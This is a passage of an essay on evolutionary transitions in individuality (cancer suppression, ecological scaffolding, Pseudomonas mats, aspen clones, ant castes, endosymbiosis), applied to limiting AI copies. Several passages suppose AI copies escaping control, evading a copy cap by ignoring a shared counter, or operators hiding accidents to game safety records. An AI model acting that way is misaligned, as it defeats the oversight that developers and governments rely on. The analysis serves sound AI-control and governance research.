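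The data are also weaker than the papers' titles suggest. If 10% of a species' animals have cancer, 20 post-mortems will still find no cases about 12% of the time. In *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025) reanalysed seven datasets with methods that account for this uncertainty. Heavier mammals had more malignant tumours but a lower risk of dying from cancer, and the size of both effects was very uncertain.

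The dispute is mostly over what "paradox" should mean. Both camps accept that large animals get far less cancer than their number of cells would predict, and take this as a sign that these animals have evolved better defences. The defences differ between species. Elephants have about 20 copies of *TP53*, a tumour-suppressing gene, while Dujon and colleagues report that rodents heavier than 10 kilograms switch off telomerase in their body cells.

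An insect colony can strengthen its control over worker reproduction during its lifetime. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* found that Florida carpenter ant workers in young colonies leave other workers' eggs alone and start to destroy them only once the colony is large. Relatedness stays the same throughout, so it cannot explain the change.

The same arithmetic applies to AI copies. If each copy has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping control in a year, a group of 100 has a 1% chance of at least one escape, and a group of 10,000 has a 63% chance. To bring the larger group back to 1%, each copy's risk would have to fall to about one in a million. A cap on the number of copies reduces the total risk by keeping groups small. These figures assume that copies fail independently, but a single input might lead every copy with the same weights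 to escape.

### Outside limits and evolved ones

Developers or governments would impose an AI copy cap from outside, whereas policing and tumour suppression evolved because collectives that had them did better. This difference affects how the copies would behave if the cap failed. Worker honeybees have evolved under policing for so long that few try to lay eggs while policing works, but a third of them become reproductive once the queen is gone. AI copies under an outside cap would not have evolved to comply in this way. They would not necessarily have a drive to reproduce either, since people have selected their ancestors mainly for usefulness. Copies might therefore show little resistance to a new cap until some evaded it and left successors.

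An outside cap could also make it harder for internal restraint to evolve. In the plasmid model, restraint evolves only when there are many more collectives than members in each. A total cap of 1,000 copies allows 100 groups of ten, which meets that condition, but only ten groups of 100, which does not. Instead of waiting for evolution, developers could train copies to refuse to start unapproved copies and to report any they find, much as warnings from honest agents slowed the spread of cheating in Vaid's networks.

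A group of AI copies that policed its members to stop them from copying themselves would still need an outside cap, because the group as a whole could still expand. Honeybee workers destroy one another's eggs, but they also raise the queens that let their colony found new ones. Internal policing might even help a group of AI copies expand, because its members would not waste resources competing with each other.

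The plasmid model also suggests putting the controls outside the copies. If each copy reads a shared counter and stops itself when the total is too high, a copy that ignores the counter gains an advantage over the rest. A copy can't gain this advantage by changing its own code if the data centre counts the running copies and blocks new ones at the limit. The developer could also control which copies have successors by restarting every copy from the same stored weights, instructions and memory. These would serve as a germ line, but the copies would lose whatever they had learned.

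## Competition imposed from outside: experiments on new collectives

Germ lines and policing spread because collectives that have them leave more descendants than those without them. This explanation assumes that collectives already reproduce. The first clumps of cells could not produce daughter clumps, so selection among clumps could not have given them that ability. Black, Bourrat and Rainey (2019), in *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality*, argue that the environment can provide a scaffold, an outside structure that makes collectives compete and leave descendants before they have evolved a way to do so themselves.

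A pond with reeds could work this way. Bacteria form a mat around each reed at the surface, where they can get oxygen. Now and then a mat sinks, and cells from a surviving mat drift over and start a new one on the bare reed. The new mat tends to resemble the one its founders came from. The spacing of the reeds and the drifting of the cells are therefore enough for mats to vary, die and leave offspring like themselves, even though they have no adaptations for reproducing.

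Some groups may not have needed a scaffold, because they could put an existing trait of their cells to a new use. Clusters of snowflake yeast, for example, came to reproduce with the help of a form of cell death that single yeast cells already had. Black and colleagues wanted to know what could happen without such a trait to reuse.

### Cells in separate patches

Their model repeats three steps:

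1. A single cell starts each patch, which holds a fixed supply of food.
2. The cells divide, eat and die. Occasionally a mutation makes a daughter cell grow slightly faster or slower than its parent.
3. After a fixed time T, the patches end. The model pools all the living cells and draws founders at random, one for each new patch, which starts with fresh food.

Inside a patch, the number of cells x and the amount of food y, both measured relative to the initial food supply, change as follows:

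dx/dt = (βy − 1)x  and  dy/dt = −βxy

Here β is the growth rate, and the unit of time is the average life of a cell. The population grows while βy is greater than 1. A population with a growth rate of 1.8 therefore peaks when about 56% of the food is left, and after that its cells die faster than they divide.

Whether fast or slow growth evolves depends on T. Suppose one patch contains fast-growing cells and another slow-growing ones. Early on, the fast patch has 1,000 cells and the slow patch 400, so an early draw takes about 71% of the founders from the fast patch. Later, the fast cells have used up most of their food and dwindled to 50, while the slow cells number 300, so a late draw takes about 86% of the founders from the slow patch. Selection can favor slow growth only if the types live apart, because if they started in one patch in equal numbers, both would run short of food together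 and the fast cells would outnumber the slow ones at both times.

Black and colleagues ran the model 50 times under each of two dispersal schedules, with each run lasting 200 generations of patches. The cells started with a growth rate of 1.8, which could not exceed 2, and their numbers initially peaked at time 16.5. With dispersal at time 10, growth rates rose to the limit. With dispersal at time 30, growth rates fell, and patches had more living cells at dispersal. The fall took longer than the rise because each slow-growing mutant first had to survive among faster-growing neighbours. This combination of slower-growing cells and more successful patches is the disputed pattern known as fitness decoupling.

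Slow growth is still a trait of single cells, so it doesn't make a patch resemble an organism. Black and colleagues therefore added a second type of cell, which eats but can neither divide nor leave, much like the body cells of an animal. When these cells did nothing useful, selection eliminated them. When they helped the other cells in their patch to disperse, late dispersal favoured them, and the chance that a division would produce one settled at 8%. Early dispersal rewards the fastest-growing patches, and these cells slow growth, so it did not favour them unless growth rates could rise above 2.

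In the model, each patch has one founder, no cell moves between patches, and all patches disperse at once. Black and colleagues say that scaffolding still works, up to a point, with more founders or staggered dispersal. They also think that conditions suitable for scaffolding are rare in nature, which might explain why multicellular life has seldom evolved.

### Changes that outlast the scaffold

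Black and colleagues acknowledge that if food stopped coming in patches, the patches would immediately stop varying, reproducing and passing on traits. For a transition to continue, the cells have to take over some of the scaffold's functions. For instance, non-dividing cells might stock a new site with food, as a seed does for its seedling. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) quotes Watson and colleagues, who describe a stage at which outside conditions can change or cease because the adaptations of the parts now maintain the population's structure.

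Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues (2024), in *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, worked out when a trait would persist. In their model, each cell uses a unit of food and then either divides or leaves for an empty patch. If cells have a fixed chance of dividing, one value of that chance is best for each size of food supply. The population moves to a new value when the supply changes and returns to the old one when the supply is restored.

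The result is different when cells can sense their neighbours. A fully coordinated cell divides when it is alone and leaves when it has neighbours, which wastes no food. In patches with 100 units of food, cells can be stable when fully coordinated or slightly uncoordinated, but intermediate levels of coordination do worse. A population that starts without coordination therefore stays without it. In patches with 20 units, the intermediate levels do not have this disadvantage, and full coordination evolves. It then remains even if the patches return to 100 units, because the population would have to pass through the intermediate levels to lose it.

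A scaffolded trait can become permanent if the old and new behaviours are both stable under ordinary conditions and the scaffold makes the old one unstable. The scaffold must also last long enough for the population to get past the dip. When Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues removed it too early, coordination disappeared. When they kept it for an intermediate time, the outcome depended on chance.

A scaffold can also be local instead of temporary. In a simulation of 980 patches, ranging from rich to very poor, coordination evolved in the poorer patches and then spread back into the rich ones, where it displaced the original behaviour. Even rare pockets of suitable conditions could therefore start a transition with wide effects.

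These results have limits. A fully coordinated collective never has more than two cells at once, and the lasting effect tends to disappear in versions of the model with large groups. The patches also remain throughout, since removing the scaffold only means making them bigger. The model shows that a behaviour can outlast the conditions that produced it, but not that a collective could survive without any outside structure.

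Living algae provide a partial parallel. In *Plasticity and the evolution of group-level regulation of cellular differentiation* (2025), Davison, Nedelcu and colleagues chilled colonies of *Eudorina elegans*, a volvocine alga whose cells normally all reproduce. Small cells resembling body cells appeared in 51% of the chilled colonies and 9% of the others. They also appeared in 57% of the next generation, which had never been chilled, compared with 19% of controls. Control over these cells had moved from the environment to the colony's own development. The colonies in that generation did not pass the trait on to their offspring, so although a shock can evidently reveal a division of labour, selection would still have to make it permanent.

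### How cheats became a reproductive stage

Experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* provide a laboratory counterpart to the reeds. In a still glass vial of broth, the bacteria soon use up the oxygen below the surface. Mutants called wrinkly spreaders produce a glue that holds daughter cells together, and they form a mat at the surface. Making glue slows a cell's growth, so new mutants that stop making it but still benefit from the mat can spread. As these smooth cells, called cheats, multiply, the mat weakens and collapses.

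Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, tested whether the smooth cells that cheat and destroy a mat could also be its way of reproducing. Like an animal's body without germ cells, a mat leaves no offspring on its own. Smooth cells could start a new mat elsewhere if some of their descendants mutated back into glue producers.

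A line could survive the experiment only by alternating between wrinkly and smooth cells. One wrinkly cell type started each mat, which had to last six days and produce smooth cells. The researchers moved only the smooth cells to a fresh vial, where they had three days to produce wrinkly cells again. The researchers then started the next mat from a single colony of the most common wrinkly type. Cells divided about once an hour, but a line took nine days to complete its cycle, so selection could act on two different timescales.

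The researchers first ran 120 lines without replacing any that failed. All were extinct by the sixth generation, mostly because they had not produced enough smooth cells in time. The researchers then divided 120 new lines into 15 populations of eight and replaced each line that failed with a randomly chosen survivor from the same population. About five of the eight lines needed replacing in each generation. At that rate, 120 lines without replacement would shrink to about one line after five generations, but with replacement every population still had living lines after ten generations.

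A second set of 15 populations went through the same procedure, except that the researchers removed the cheats and used wrinkly cells to start both phases. The comparison shows what the smooth stage contributed:

| After ten generations | Smooth cells start the second phase | Wrinkly cells start both phases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success of lines at leaving new mats | Rose | Rose |
| Number of cells in a mat | Fell | Rose |
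| Production of smooth cells | Earlier and more reliable | Later and less common |

Better cell growth explained the success of the lines from which cheats were removed. The lines that reproduced through cheats succeeded instead because they had become better at switching between the two cell types, and they produced smooth cells most reliably on day six, when the researchers collected them. The improvement in these lines was only modestly significant (p = 0.039), but the opposite trends in switching under the two regimes are harder to attribute to chance.

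In the most successful line, Hammerschmidt and colleagues found a genetic switch. A mutation had damaged a DNA repair gene, *mutS*, which made the cells prone to gain or lose a DNA letter in runs of the letter G. One such run lies in a gene that controls glue production. An extra G turned the glue off, and losing it turned the glue back on. The switch arose in one line and spread to all eight places in its population. Repairing *mutS* made the line switch more slowly and less reliably.

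The cheats had therefore become something like a germ line. Their appearance still destroyed the mat, but new mats could only grow from them, so selection among lines favoured producing them on schedule. This arrangement depended on the researchers, who chose which cells to transfer and transferred them.

The lines also had to stay separate, even during dispersal. Rose and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*, compared lines that never mixed with lines whose mats were kept apart but whose smooth cells competed with one another during the dispersal stage. Mixing favoured traits that helped cells grow, at the expense of traits that helped groups.

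### What happens when few groups die

Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, continued the experiment for another ten generations. They used the line with the switch and a version in which they had repaired *mutS*, and grew each in standard vials and in vials twice as wide. Each of the four treatments had 48 lines in six populations of eight, and survivors again replaced lines that failed. Wide vials need a stronger mat, and in the first generation 40 of 96 mats collapsed in them, compared with 3 of 96 in standard vials.

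| | Standard vials | Wide vials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the switch | Few lines died, and performance declined after the third generation | Many died at first, and all the evolved lines tested did better than their ancestor |
| Without the switch | Many died, with no overall improvement | Nearly all died out, until a new mutation restored fast switching |

In the last of these treatments, every line would have gone extinct by the third generation without a mutation in *mutL*, a related repair gene. The mutation appeared in one vial in the second generation, and that vial's descendants eventually filled all 48 places. When the researchers reversed the mutation, most of the benefit disappeared.

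The lines with the switch in standard vials had the easiest conditions but got worse. Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues think this was probably because so few lines died. Without vacancies, a good line could not replace a poor one. Selection would then have acted mainly on the cells within each line, and traits that helped the line as a whole would have declined. They did not test this explanation directly by varying the death rate alone, but it fits the Price equation, in which the between-collective term is zero when all collectives leave equal numbers of offspring.

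Deaths alone are not enough to improve a population either. Without the switch, many lines in standard vials died and survivors replaced them, but the population did not improve. One line happened to survive when the other seven in its population failed, and it ended the experiment with 11 descendants, although tests gave no clear sign that it was better than its ancestor. This is drift, which is change due to chance rather than differences in fitness. Turnover helps good collectives spread only if their success depends on something they can pass on.

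These experiments have not shown that the new collectives can do without their scaffold. After 20 generations, the lines still depended on researchers to move them between vials. The procedure also requires the two cell types to form colonies that look different, which leaves little chance of evolving a switch that works by gene regulation, as development does in animals and plants. Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues have since dropped that requirement and report that lines can then evolve such control.

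### A copy cap compared with a scaffold

A copy cap resembles a scaffold in one respect, because both limit the number of places. In the experiments, the other features of the scaffold turned this limit into competition between groups:

| Feature | *Pseudomonas* experiments | Copy cap alone | Who could add it for AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited places | Eight vials per population | Yes | Already present |
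| Separate groups | Lines never mixed | No | Developers who keep each team's memory and files apart |
| Loss of some groups | Lines that failed to complete the cycle ended | No | Developers who retire systems, or customers who cancel them |
| Reseeding from survivors | A surviving line filled each vacancy | No | Developers who copy an existing team to start a new one |

Suppose ten teams of 100 copies each fill a total cap of 1,000 copies. If no team ever closes, even teams that earn more than others can't produce new ones, so there are no generations of teams for selection to act on.

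Selection can still act among the copies within each team, for example through the notes they pass on. A team could then deteriorate for the same reason as the bacterial lines that rarely died. In the earlier example of cooperators and hoarders, cooperators gained under a total cap because a fresh draw from all the offspring filled the places in each generation. A cap alone would not provide that turnover.

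Developers are best placed to impose this competition between collectives. They already retire models and replace them with successors, although this usually replaces a whole lineage at once, and there are few major developers. A company would match the experiments more closely if it regularly shut down its worst teams of copies and replaced them with copies of its best teams, including their instructions, memory and division of roles. Teams would then have offspring that resembled them. If the company instead picked the most successful copies from all its teams and mixed them to form new ones, it would repeat the mixed treatment of Rose and colleagues, and might favour copies that did well at their teammates' expense.

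The timing of retirement would matter as much as it did in the patch model. A company that judged teams of coding agents after a week would favour those that finished quickly, even if their code was hard to maintain, while one that waited a year would favour teams whose code still worked. The cap itself would not determine which of these traits spread.

Governments could also add turnover by making permits to run copies expire and reissuing them to the operators with the best safety records. This would make a cap more like a scaffold, but it would select for anything that improved the safety record, including skill at hiding accidents.

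Markets already close some businesses and let others grow. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey points out that businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. AI could change this if a company's routines, knowledge and training methods became part of a system that someone could copy to a new site with new staff. Competition would then favour the combinations of business and AI that produced the most descendants like themselves. Rainey expects that such businesses would tend to choose and keep people who complied with the system. A cap on the number of sites might slow this, but would not prevent it if failing businesses kept freeing places.

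People could also build such a structure on purpose. Rainey's earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, discusses using contrived scaffolds to engineer transitions from the top down. A developer who did this with teams of copies could stop at any time by no longer copying whole teams, but the teams might stay integrated even then, unless the developer went back to older weights. This could happen if copies had come to work well only with their teammates, and partly independent copies did worse than both fully integrated and fully independent ones.

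## Growth and survival in place of copying

In the experiments on bacterial mats, selection worked because surviving lines filled the places of those that failed. Under a strict cap on copies, an AI lineage might have no place for a new copy, but it could still outlast its rivals or gain more computing power than they do. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether differences in survival and growth are enough for natural selection, and about how much such selection could produce.

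### Selection by survival alone

In *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages* (2008), Frédéric Bouchard proposed assessing fitness by how well a lineage persists rather than by how many offspring it leaves. The idea came from organisms and systems whose offspring are hard to count, such as colonial organisms, ecosystems, and plants that spread by sending up new stems.

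The biologist Ford Doolittle applied similar reasoning to the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things together keep the Earth habitable. The Earth has one biosphere, which leaves no offspring, so ordinary natural selection cannot explain how it came to regulate itself. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* (2025) sets out Doolittle's alternative. In a population of things that could last forever but never reproduce or compete, some will happen to change in ways that help them survive. As others disappear, a growing share of those that remain will have such changes.

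The same would happen to AI systems that nobody replaced. Suppose that, of 100 systems, half each have a 1% chance of being shut down each month and the other half a 5% chance. After two years, about 39 of the more durable systems and 15 of the others remain, so the durable share has risen from 50% to 73%. After ten years, nearly all the survivors are durable, but only about 15 are left.

Peter Godfrey-Smith called selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process". Such selection can explain why a trait became common among the survivors, but it explains much less about how a complicated trait arose. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* (2025) describes the worry that, without replication and new mutations, selection may only sort the initial variation, which can then never increase.

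Copying helps build complicated traits because it gives each improvement more chances to lead to another. Suppose a useful ability takes two improvements, one after the other, and each month a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the next one. Among 100 systems, the first improvement appears after about ten months on average. If copies of the improved system then quickly fill all 100 places, the second improvement takes about another ten months. Without copying, each system has to make both improvements itself, and the first to do so takes about 11 years on average.

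Doolittle's population gains new variation because its members can change during their lifetimes. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* adds that selection at a lower level, such as among the organisms in a biosphere, could produce some of these changes as by-products. The paper defends calling the process Darwinian on the grounds that it explains why the survivors have the traits they do. That use of the word is reasonable, but it does not change how long the second improvement takes to arrive.

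### Simulations without parents

In *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) simulated selection among units that have no parents. Small compartments produce units of two types, A and B, at random. A unit can alter its compartment so that the compartment later produces more units of the same type. Biologists call this niche construction, and a standard example is a beaver dam, which benefits later generations of beavers. At regular intervals the program removes every unit, so only the changes to the compartments carry over.

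The first simulations looked at a single compartment and gave each type a different advantage:

| Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only A alters the compartment | Produced twice as fast at first | A reaches 83% after two extinctions if resources are unlimited |
| Alters it twice as effectively as B | Produced twice as fast at first | B leads at first, but A overtakes it |
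| Only A alters the compartment | Lasts twice as long | A quickly dominates |
| Alters it twice as effectively as B | Lasts twice as long | Similar numbers of both |
| Alters it four times as effectively as B | Lasts twice as long | A dominates even before the first extinction |

Papale and colleagues then linked 100 compartments in a grid, only one of which produced any A at the start. At each extinction, a unit had a 1% chance of moving to a neighbouring compartment instead of disappearing. B lasted twice as long as A but could not alter its surroundings. A made up most of the population after 20 extinctions and nearly all of it after 35. When A had a weaker effect on the compartments, the two types could coexist.

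Papale and colleagues conclude that selection needs the mix of types in a population to have some stability over time, and that inheritance from parents is only one way to provide it. They call this stability "memory", but it is a property of the whole population, unlike the notes an AI system keeps.

The simulations do not answer Godfrey-Smith's objection. No new types ever appear, so the results show proportions changing, not an adaptation being built, as Papale and colleagues acknowledge. The program also includes a rule that each type promotes its own kind, which has much of the effect that heredity has elsewhere. The most striking result also involves a kind of multiplication. In the grid, compartments dominated by A increased from one to nearly 100, which Papale and colleagues suggest could be a precursor of reproduction.

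*From episodes to populations* (2026) describes another model, which does allow new variation. Patterns form through chance interactions, and stable ones become common because they last longer. Common patterns then take part in more of the interactions that form new ones. Survivors can therefore influence which patterns appear next without copying themselves, so variation need not shrink as it would in a closed set of survivors.

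AI systems resemble the units in these simulations in one way, because developers produce their copies. If thousands of businesses build software around a model's habits and output format, its developer has a reason to give the next model the same ones, even if it trains that model from scratch. The old model would then influence its successors even after the developer had shut down every copy of it. A copy cap would not prevent this, because it limits how many copies run, not what customers build around them.

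### A forest that may be one tree

Growth gives a lineage more than survival does, because a larger lineage has more places where an improvement can arise. The hard case for biologists is Pando, a stand of quaking aspen in Utah that covers about 43 hectares and has some 47,000 stems, all descended from one seed. A stem lives for about 110 years on average, but the roots keep sending up new ones, and genetic evidence suggests that the stand is between 12,000 and 37,000 years old. Its size probably helps it last, since it leaves little room for other plants' seedlings and can lose many stems to deer without dying.

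Pando, an aspen clone, could be a population of 47,000 trees that reproduce through their roots, or one tree that has grown very large. Selection among the stems is ordinary natural selection if each stem is an individual. But if Pando is the individual, it has mostly grown and survived, and selection would have to act on differences between it and other aspen clones. Seedlings start from a single cell but new stems do not, so no bottleneck marks where one individual ends and the next begins.

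The stems are not quite identical. Researchers who sequenced leaves from 89 of them found nearly 4,000 probable mutations that had arisen since the seed sprouted, but stems close together were barely more alike than distant ones. This may be because roots spread fast enough to mix the mutations across the stand. Alternatively, aspens may protect the cells that form new stems, so that many of the mutations in leaves are not passed on. In that case, selection among stems would have much less inherited variation to act on than the number of mutations suggests.

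Growth also does not preserve every trait. Aspens can reproduce by seed as well as through their roots, and Ally, Ritland and Otto (2010) found in *Aging in a Long-Lived Clonal Tree* that the male fertility of aspen clones declines with age. Spreading through roots does not require fertility, so a clone can apparently keep spreading for thousands of years despite this decline. An AI lineage that survived through repeated updates might likewise lose abilities that nobody used or tested.

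Growth could replace copying in the example of the two improvements. If the first improved system grew until it had as much computing power as all 100 systems had before, and its chance of improving rose in proportion, the second improvement would again take about ten months. The improvement would also have to reach the whole system. A useful mutation in one aspen stem cannot spread to existing stems, but a developer can install better weights everywhere at once. Growth may therefore be a better substitute for copying in AI than in trees.

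### Counting computing power

Whether selection shows up in a population that cannot multiply depends on what one counts. Suppose that ten AI lineages have one copy each and equal computing power. The computing power of five of them grows by 10% a month, and that of the other five by 5%:

| Month | Faster lineages' share of copies | Faster lineages' share of computing power | Average growth rate, weighted by computing power |
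| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 12 | 50% | 64% | 8.2% |
| 24 | 50% | 75% | 8.8% |
| 60 | 50% | 94% | 9.7% |

After 24 months, each faster lineage has about 9.8 times its original computing power and each slower one about 3.2 times. In the Price equation, the covariance between growth rate and fitness is zero if fitness means the number of copies, because every lineage still has one copy. If fitness means growth in computing power, the covariance is positive and accounts for the whole rise in the faster lineages' share of computing power from 50% to 75%. This is selection on the lineages' traits only if those traits, and not their owners' money, cause the difference in growth.

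As expected from Godfrey-Smith's objection, the average growth rate in the example approaches 10% but cannot exceed it unless one of the lineages changes. Developers do change their systems, so real lineages would not be limited to the best starting rate, but the improvement would come from the developers' work as well as from selection.

Differences in growth can become differences in survival. Each slower lineage starts with 10% of the total computing power and falls below 1% after about 64 months. It still has more computing power than it started with, so it could survive. But if the lineages compete for the same customers, and a lineage with less than 1% of the total cannot cover its costs, the five slower lineages will shut down. Someone who counted only copies would see no selection for more than five years and then see half the population disappear.

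### Whether larger collectives become more integrated

If growth replaces copying, the successful lineages will be large. Larger bodies and colonies tend to have a more elaborate division of labour, and the size-complexity hypothesis holds that size is the cause. It predicts that, in lineages that have already gone through a major transition, selection favours more specialised parts as the number of parts increases.

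*Colony Size Evolution and the Origin of Eusociality in Corbiculate Bees* summarises a mechanism that Bourke proposed for insect colonies, based on conflict over reproduction. Each worker in a colony of ten might have a one in ten chance of replacing the queen, but in a colony of 10,000 the chance is negligible, and far more nestmates can stop a worker from laying eggs. A worker in a large colony therefore loses little by giving up the ability to reproduce, so selection can favour bodies better suited to work.

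Bell-Roberts, Turner and colleagues (2024), in *Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes in ants*, give two other reasons. Larger groups have more tasks to do, and they can keep the proportions of specialists closer to the ideal. If each worker has a 10% chance of becoming a soldier, a colony of ten has no soldiers 35% of the time, while a colony of 100 almost always has some.

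Ants provide the best evidence. In *Colony size predicts division of labour in attine ants*, Ferguson-Gow, Sumner and colleagues (2014) found that attine species with larger colonies had more varied workers and a sharper division between workers and queens. But this correlation could also arise because specialised workers make larger colonies possible.

Bell-Roberts and colleagues collected data on 794 ant species to find out whether large colonies or multiple worker castes came first. Colonies ranged from 7 ants to nearly 15 million, and the team counted only physical castes, types of worker whose bodies differ for life. Three methods of reconstructing the ants' evolution indicated that large colonies led to more castes. In one of these analyses, extra castes evolved only in lineages with colonies of more than 300 ants. The number of males a queen mates with had no direct effect on the number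 of castes. Size was not sufficient, though, because 76% of the species had only one worker caste.

Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers*, studied reproduction in 546 ant species. Workers in large colonies were more likely to lose the ability to mate, and the size difference between queens and workers also tended to increase. But colony size had no detectable effect on whether workers became completely sterile. One analysis of only 44 species suggested that larger colonies led workers to lose reproductive ability and that this loss also helped colonies grow.

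Turner and colleagues' reconstruction suggests that control over reproduction came before specialised bodies. Workers of the earliest ants could probably mate and produce young of both sexes, but did not reproduce while a queen was present. Their descendants mostly lost the ability in stages. But workers regained the ability to mate about five times and evolved out of complete sterility about 20 times. These estimates are uncertain, but they fit poorly with Boomsma and Gawne's view that permanent castes are a point of no return.

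Among multicellular species, those with more cells also have more cell types. Turner and colleagues list it as an open question whether having more cells causes this, as larger colonies seem to do in ants, and whether group size has a similar effect in insects that have not become superorganisms. The evidence therefore supports the idea that size can deepen integration after a transition, but not that it can cause one.

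The reasons behind the hypothesis apply unevenly to AI. Bourke's mechanism assumes parts that would otherwise gain by reproducing, but most AI copies could not gain this way. Developers can also assign roles directly, so a small team need not end up without a programmer by chance. The main reason left for specialisation is the greater number of tasks. In all these studies, size means the number of parts. A copy cap would limit that number, but a lineage that grows by giving one copy more computing power may not gain any parts.

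### Yeast that grew large but did not specialise

Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues tested how far a simple group of cells could evolve under selection for size alone (*De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, 2023). They deleted one gene in baker's yeast so that daughter cells stayed attached to their mothers, forming branched clusters called snowflake yeast. Every day they let the clusters grow, picked those that sank fastest, and moved them to fresh food. They repeated this 600 times, over about 3,000 generations of yeast.

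Of the 15 populations, the five that could not use oxygen all evolved clusters visible to the naked eye. In those five, the average cluster went from about 100 cells to about 450,000, and its volume increased about 20,000 times. The ten populations that used oxygen stayed microscopic. Oxygen reaches only the outer cells of a cluster, so a smaller proportion of cells could use it in larger clusters.

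Large clusters of the original yeast would have broken apart because growing cells push against one another until the bonds between them snap. The cells first evolved a longer shape, which left more space inside the cluster and reduced the strain. Later the branches grew so tangled around one another that a cluster held together even when some bonds broke. The material went from weaker than gelatin to about as tough as wood.

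Bozdag and colleagues see this as selection on the groups themselves, because a single cell has no cluster size or cluster toughness. The clusters also reproduce, by shedding smaller clusters that grow in turn. But the number of cells in a cluster rose about 4,500-fold without a division of labour, and cells deep inside a cluster have the same size and shape as those near its surface. More time might produce a division of labour, but the experiment selected only for fast sinking, which does not require specialised cells.

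Large size does not always create the problems that specialisation would solve. *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* reports that large clusters of yeast can keep growing exponentially without evolving any equivalent of blood vessels. As the cells consume nutrients, they change the density of the liquid around them, which makes it flow and bring in more food. Biologists had expected cells in the middle of a large cluster to run short of food unless the yeast evolved some way to transport it.

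Yeast can also become large more easily, by clumping. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* (2023) compares snowflake yeast with floc yeast, whose separate cells stick together. Floc yeast reached visible size by becoming stickier, while snowflake yeast needed several innovations over 400 to 600 transfers. But each snowflake cluster grows from one founder, which the comparison of clonal and gathering species suggested is the better starting point for complex, integrated bodies.

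The difference matters for AI because a company can quickly build a very large system by connecting agents from many suppliers, much as floc yeast forms a clump. Engineers could not tell how integrated the agents were from their number or the computing power they use, but could learn more by running parts of the system separately, as in the test of counterfactual fitness.

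## Merging separate lineages

When a system combines agents from several suppliers, the agents do not start with the shared interests that cells in a snowflake yeast cluster have. The archaeon and the bacterium that became the eukaryotic cell did not start with them either, yet their descendants have reproduced as a single unit for well over a billion years.

### How two microbes became one cell

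The merger that produced mitochondria began with two kinds of microbe living close together. One popular idea is that they fed each other, as microbes do today when two species break down a substance that neither can break down alone. Zachar and Boza (2020), in *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes*, warn against assuming this just because mitochondria are useful now. The host may have eaten bacteria and failed to digest some of them, or the bacterium may have been a parasite. No direct evidence favours any of these beginnings, but some partnerships inside cells evolved from exploitation, and Zachar and Boza found no evidence of any that evolved from mutual feeding.

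The partners became dependent on each other as each gave up something that the other supplied. The host stopped producing energy at its own outer membrane, and genes that the bacterium needed moved to the host's nucleus. In *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026) point out that such changes can leave two partners unable to live apart even if neither does better than it did alone.

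Once a gene transferred from the bacterium worked in the nucleus and the cell could send the resulting protein back into the bacterium, the bacterium could lose its own copy of the gene without harm. According to *What's in a name?*, biologists widely accept that this arrangement distinguishes an organelle, such as a mitochondrion, from a bacterium that merely lives inside a cell.

A host can gain a lot of control over its endosymbiont in a few steps. *Paulinella*, an amoeba, acquired a photosynthetic bacterium much more recently than eukaryotes acquired mitochondria. *Loss of key endosymbiont genes may facilitate early host control* proposes that whole chains of reactions came under the host's control when the bacterium lost a few central genes, leaving only the versions of those genes in the host's nucleus.

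Joint inheritance requires the partners to divide together. In eukaryotes, the nucleus controls how mitochondria divide and reach the daughter cells. The single-celled *Angomonas deanei* has a less integrated bacterial partner, but its nucleus already controls the bacterium's division. *Host-encoded ETP2 is involved in recruiting the dynamin-like protein ETP9* (Maurya, Cadena and colleagues, 2025) identifies another host protein involved.

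These steps need not have happened in this order. *In the beginning was the word* compares the process to domestication, in which control over breeding comes first. Many bacteria that live inside other cells have lost the ability to reproduce independently but are less integrated than mitochondria.

Close partnerships between microbes are common, but very few have become as integrated as the eukaryotic cell. *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* finds only two recent partnerships with clear evidence that host proteins have replaced hundreds of the bacterium's own. The hosts are *Paulinella* and the marine alga *Braarudosphaera*.

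### Why shared reproduction matters more than cooperation

A helpful partner can evolve into a harmful one if it can reproduce at the other's expense. Lynch and colleagues model this for hosts that each carry many bacteria. As with plasmids, selection within a host favours the variants that multiply fastest, while selection among hosts favours slower-multiplying ones, but only weakly if bacteria can move between hosts.

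The simplest version of the model leaves out any harm to the host and shows how much movement helps selfish variants to spread. If mutation favours neither type, the share of the relevant sites in the bacterium's genome that carry the selfish variant settles at:

1 / (1 + e^(−2β(K + 2Nm)))

Suppose that N = 10,000 hosts carry K = 100 bacteria each, and the variant's advantage inside a host is β = 0.1%. If bacteria never move between hosts (m = 0), the selfish share is about 55%, little more than the 50% expected by chance. If each host has a 10% chance of taking in an outside bacterium each generation (m = 0.1), the share is over 98%.

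When selfish variants do harm the host, strict inheritance of the bacteria from parent to offspring can align their interests with the host's. But Lynch and colleagues find that the bacteria still evolve to exploit their hosts if the host population is too small. According to *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts*, part of the benefit of strict inheritance comes from making the bacteria in each host more alike. Bacteria that can infect new hosts may therefore still evolve to help them if very few bacteria start each infection.

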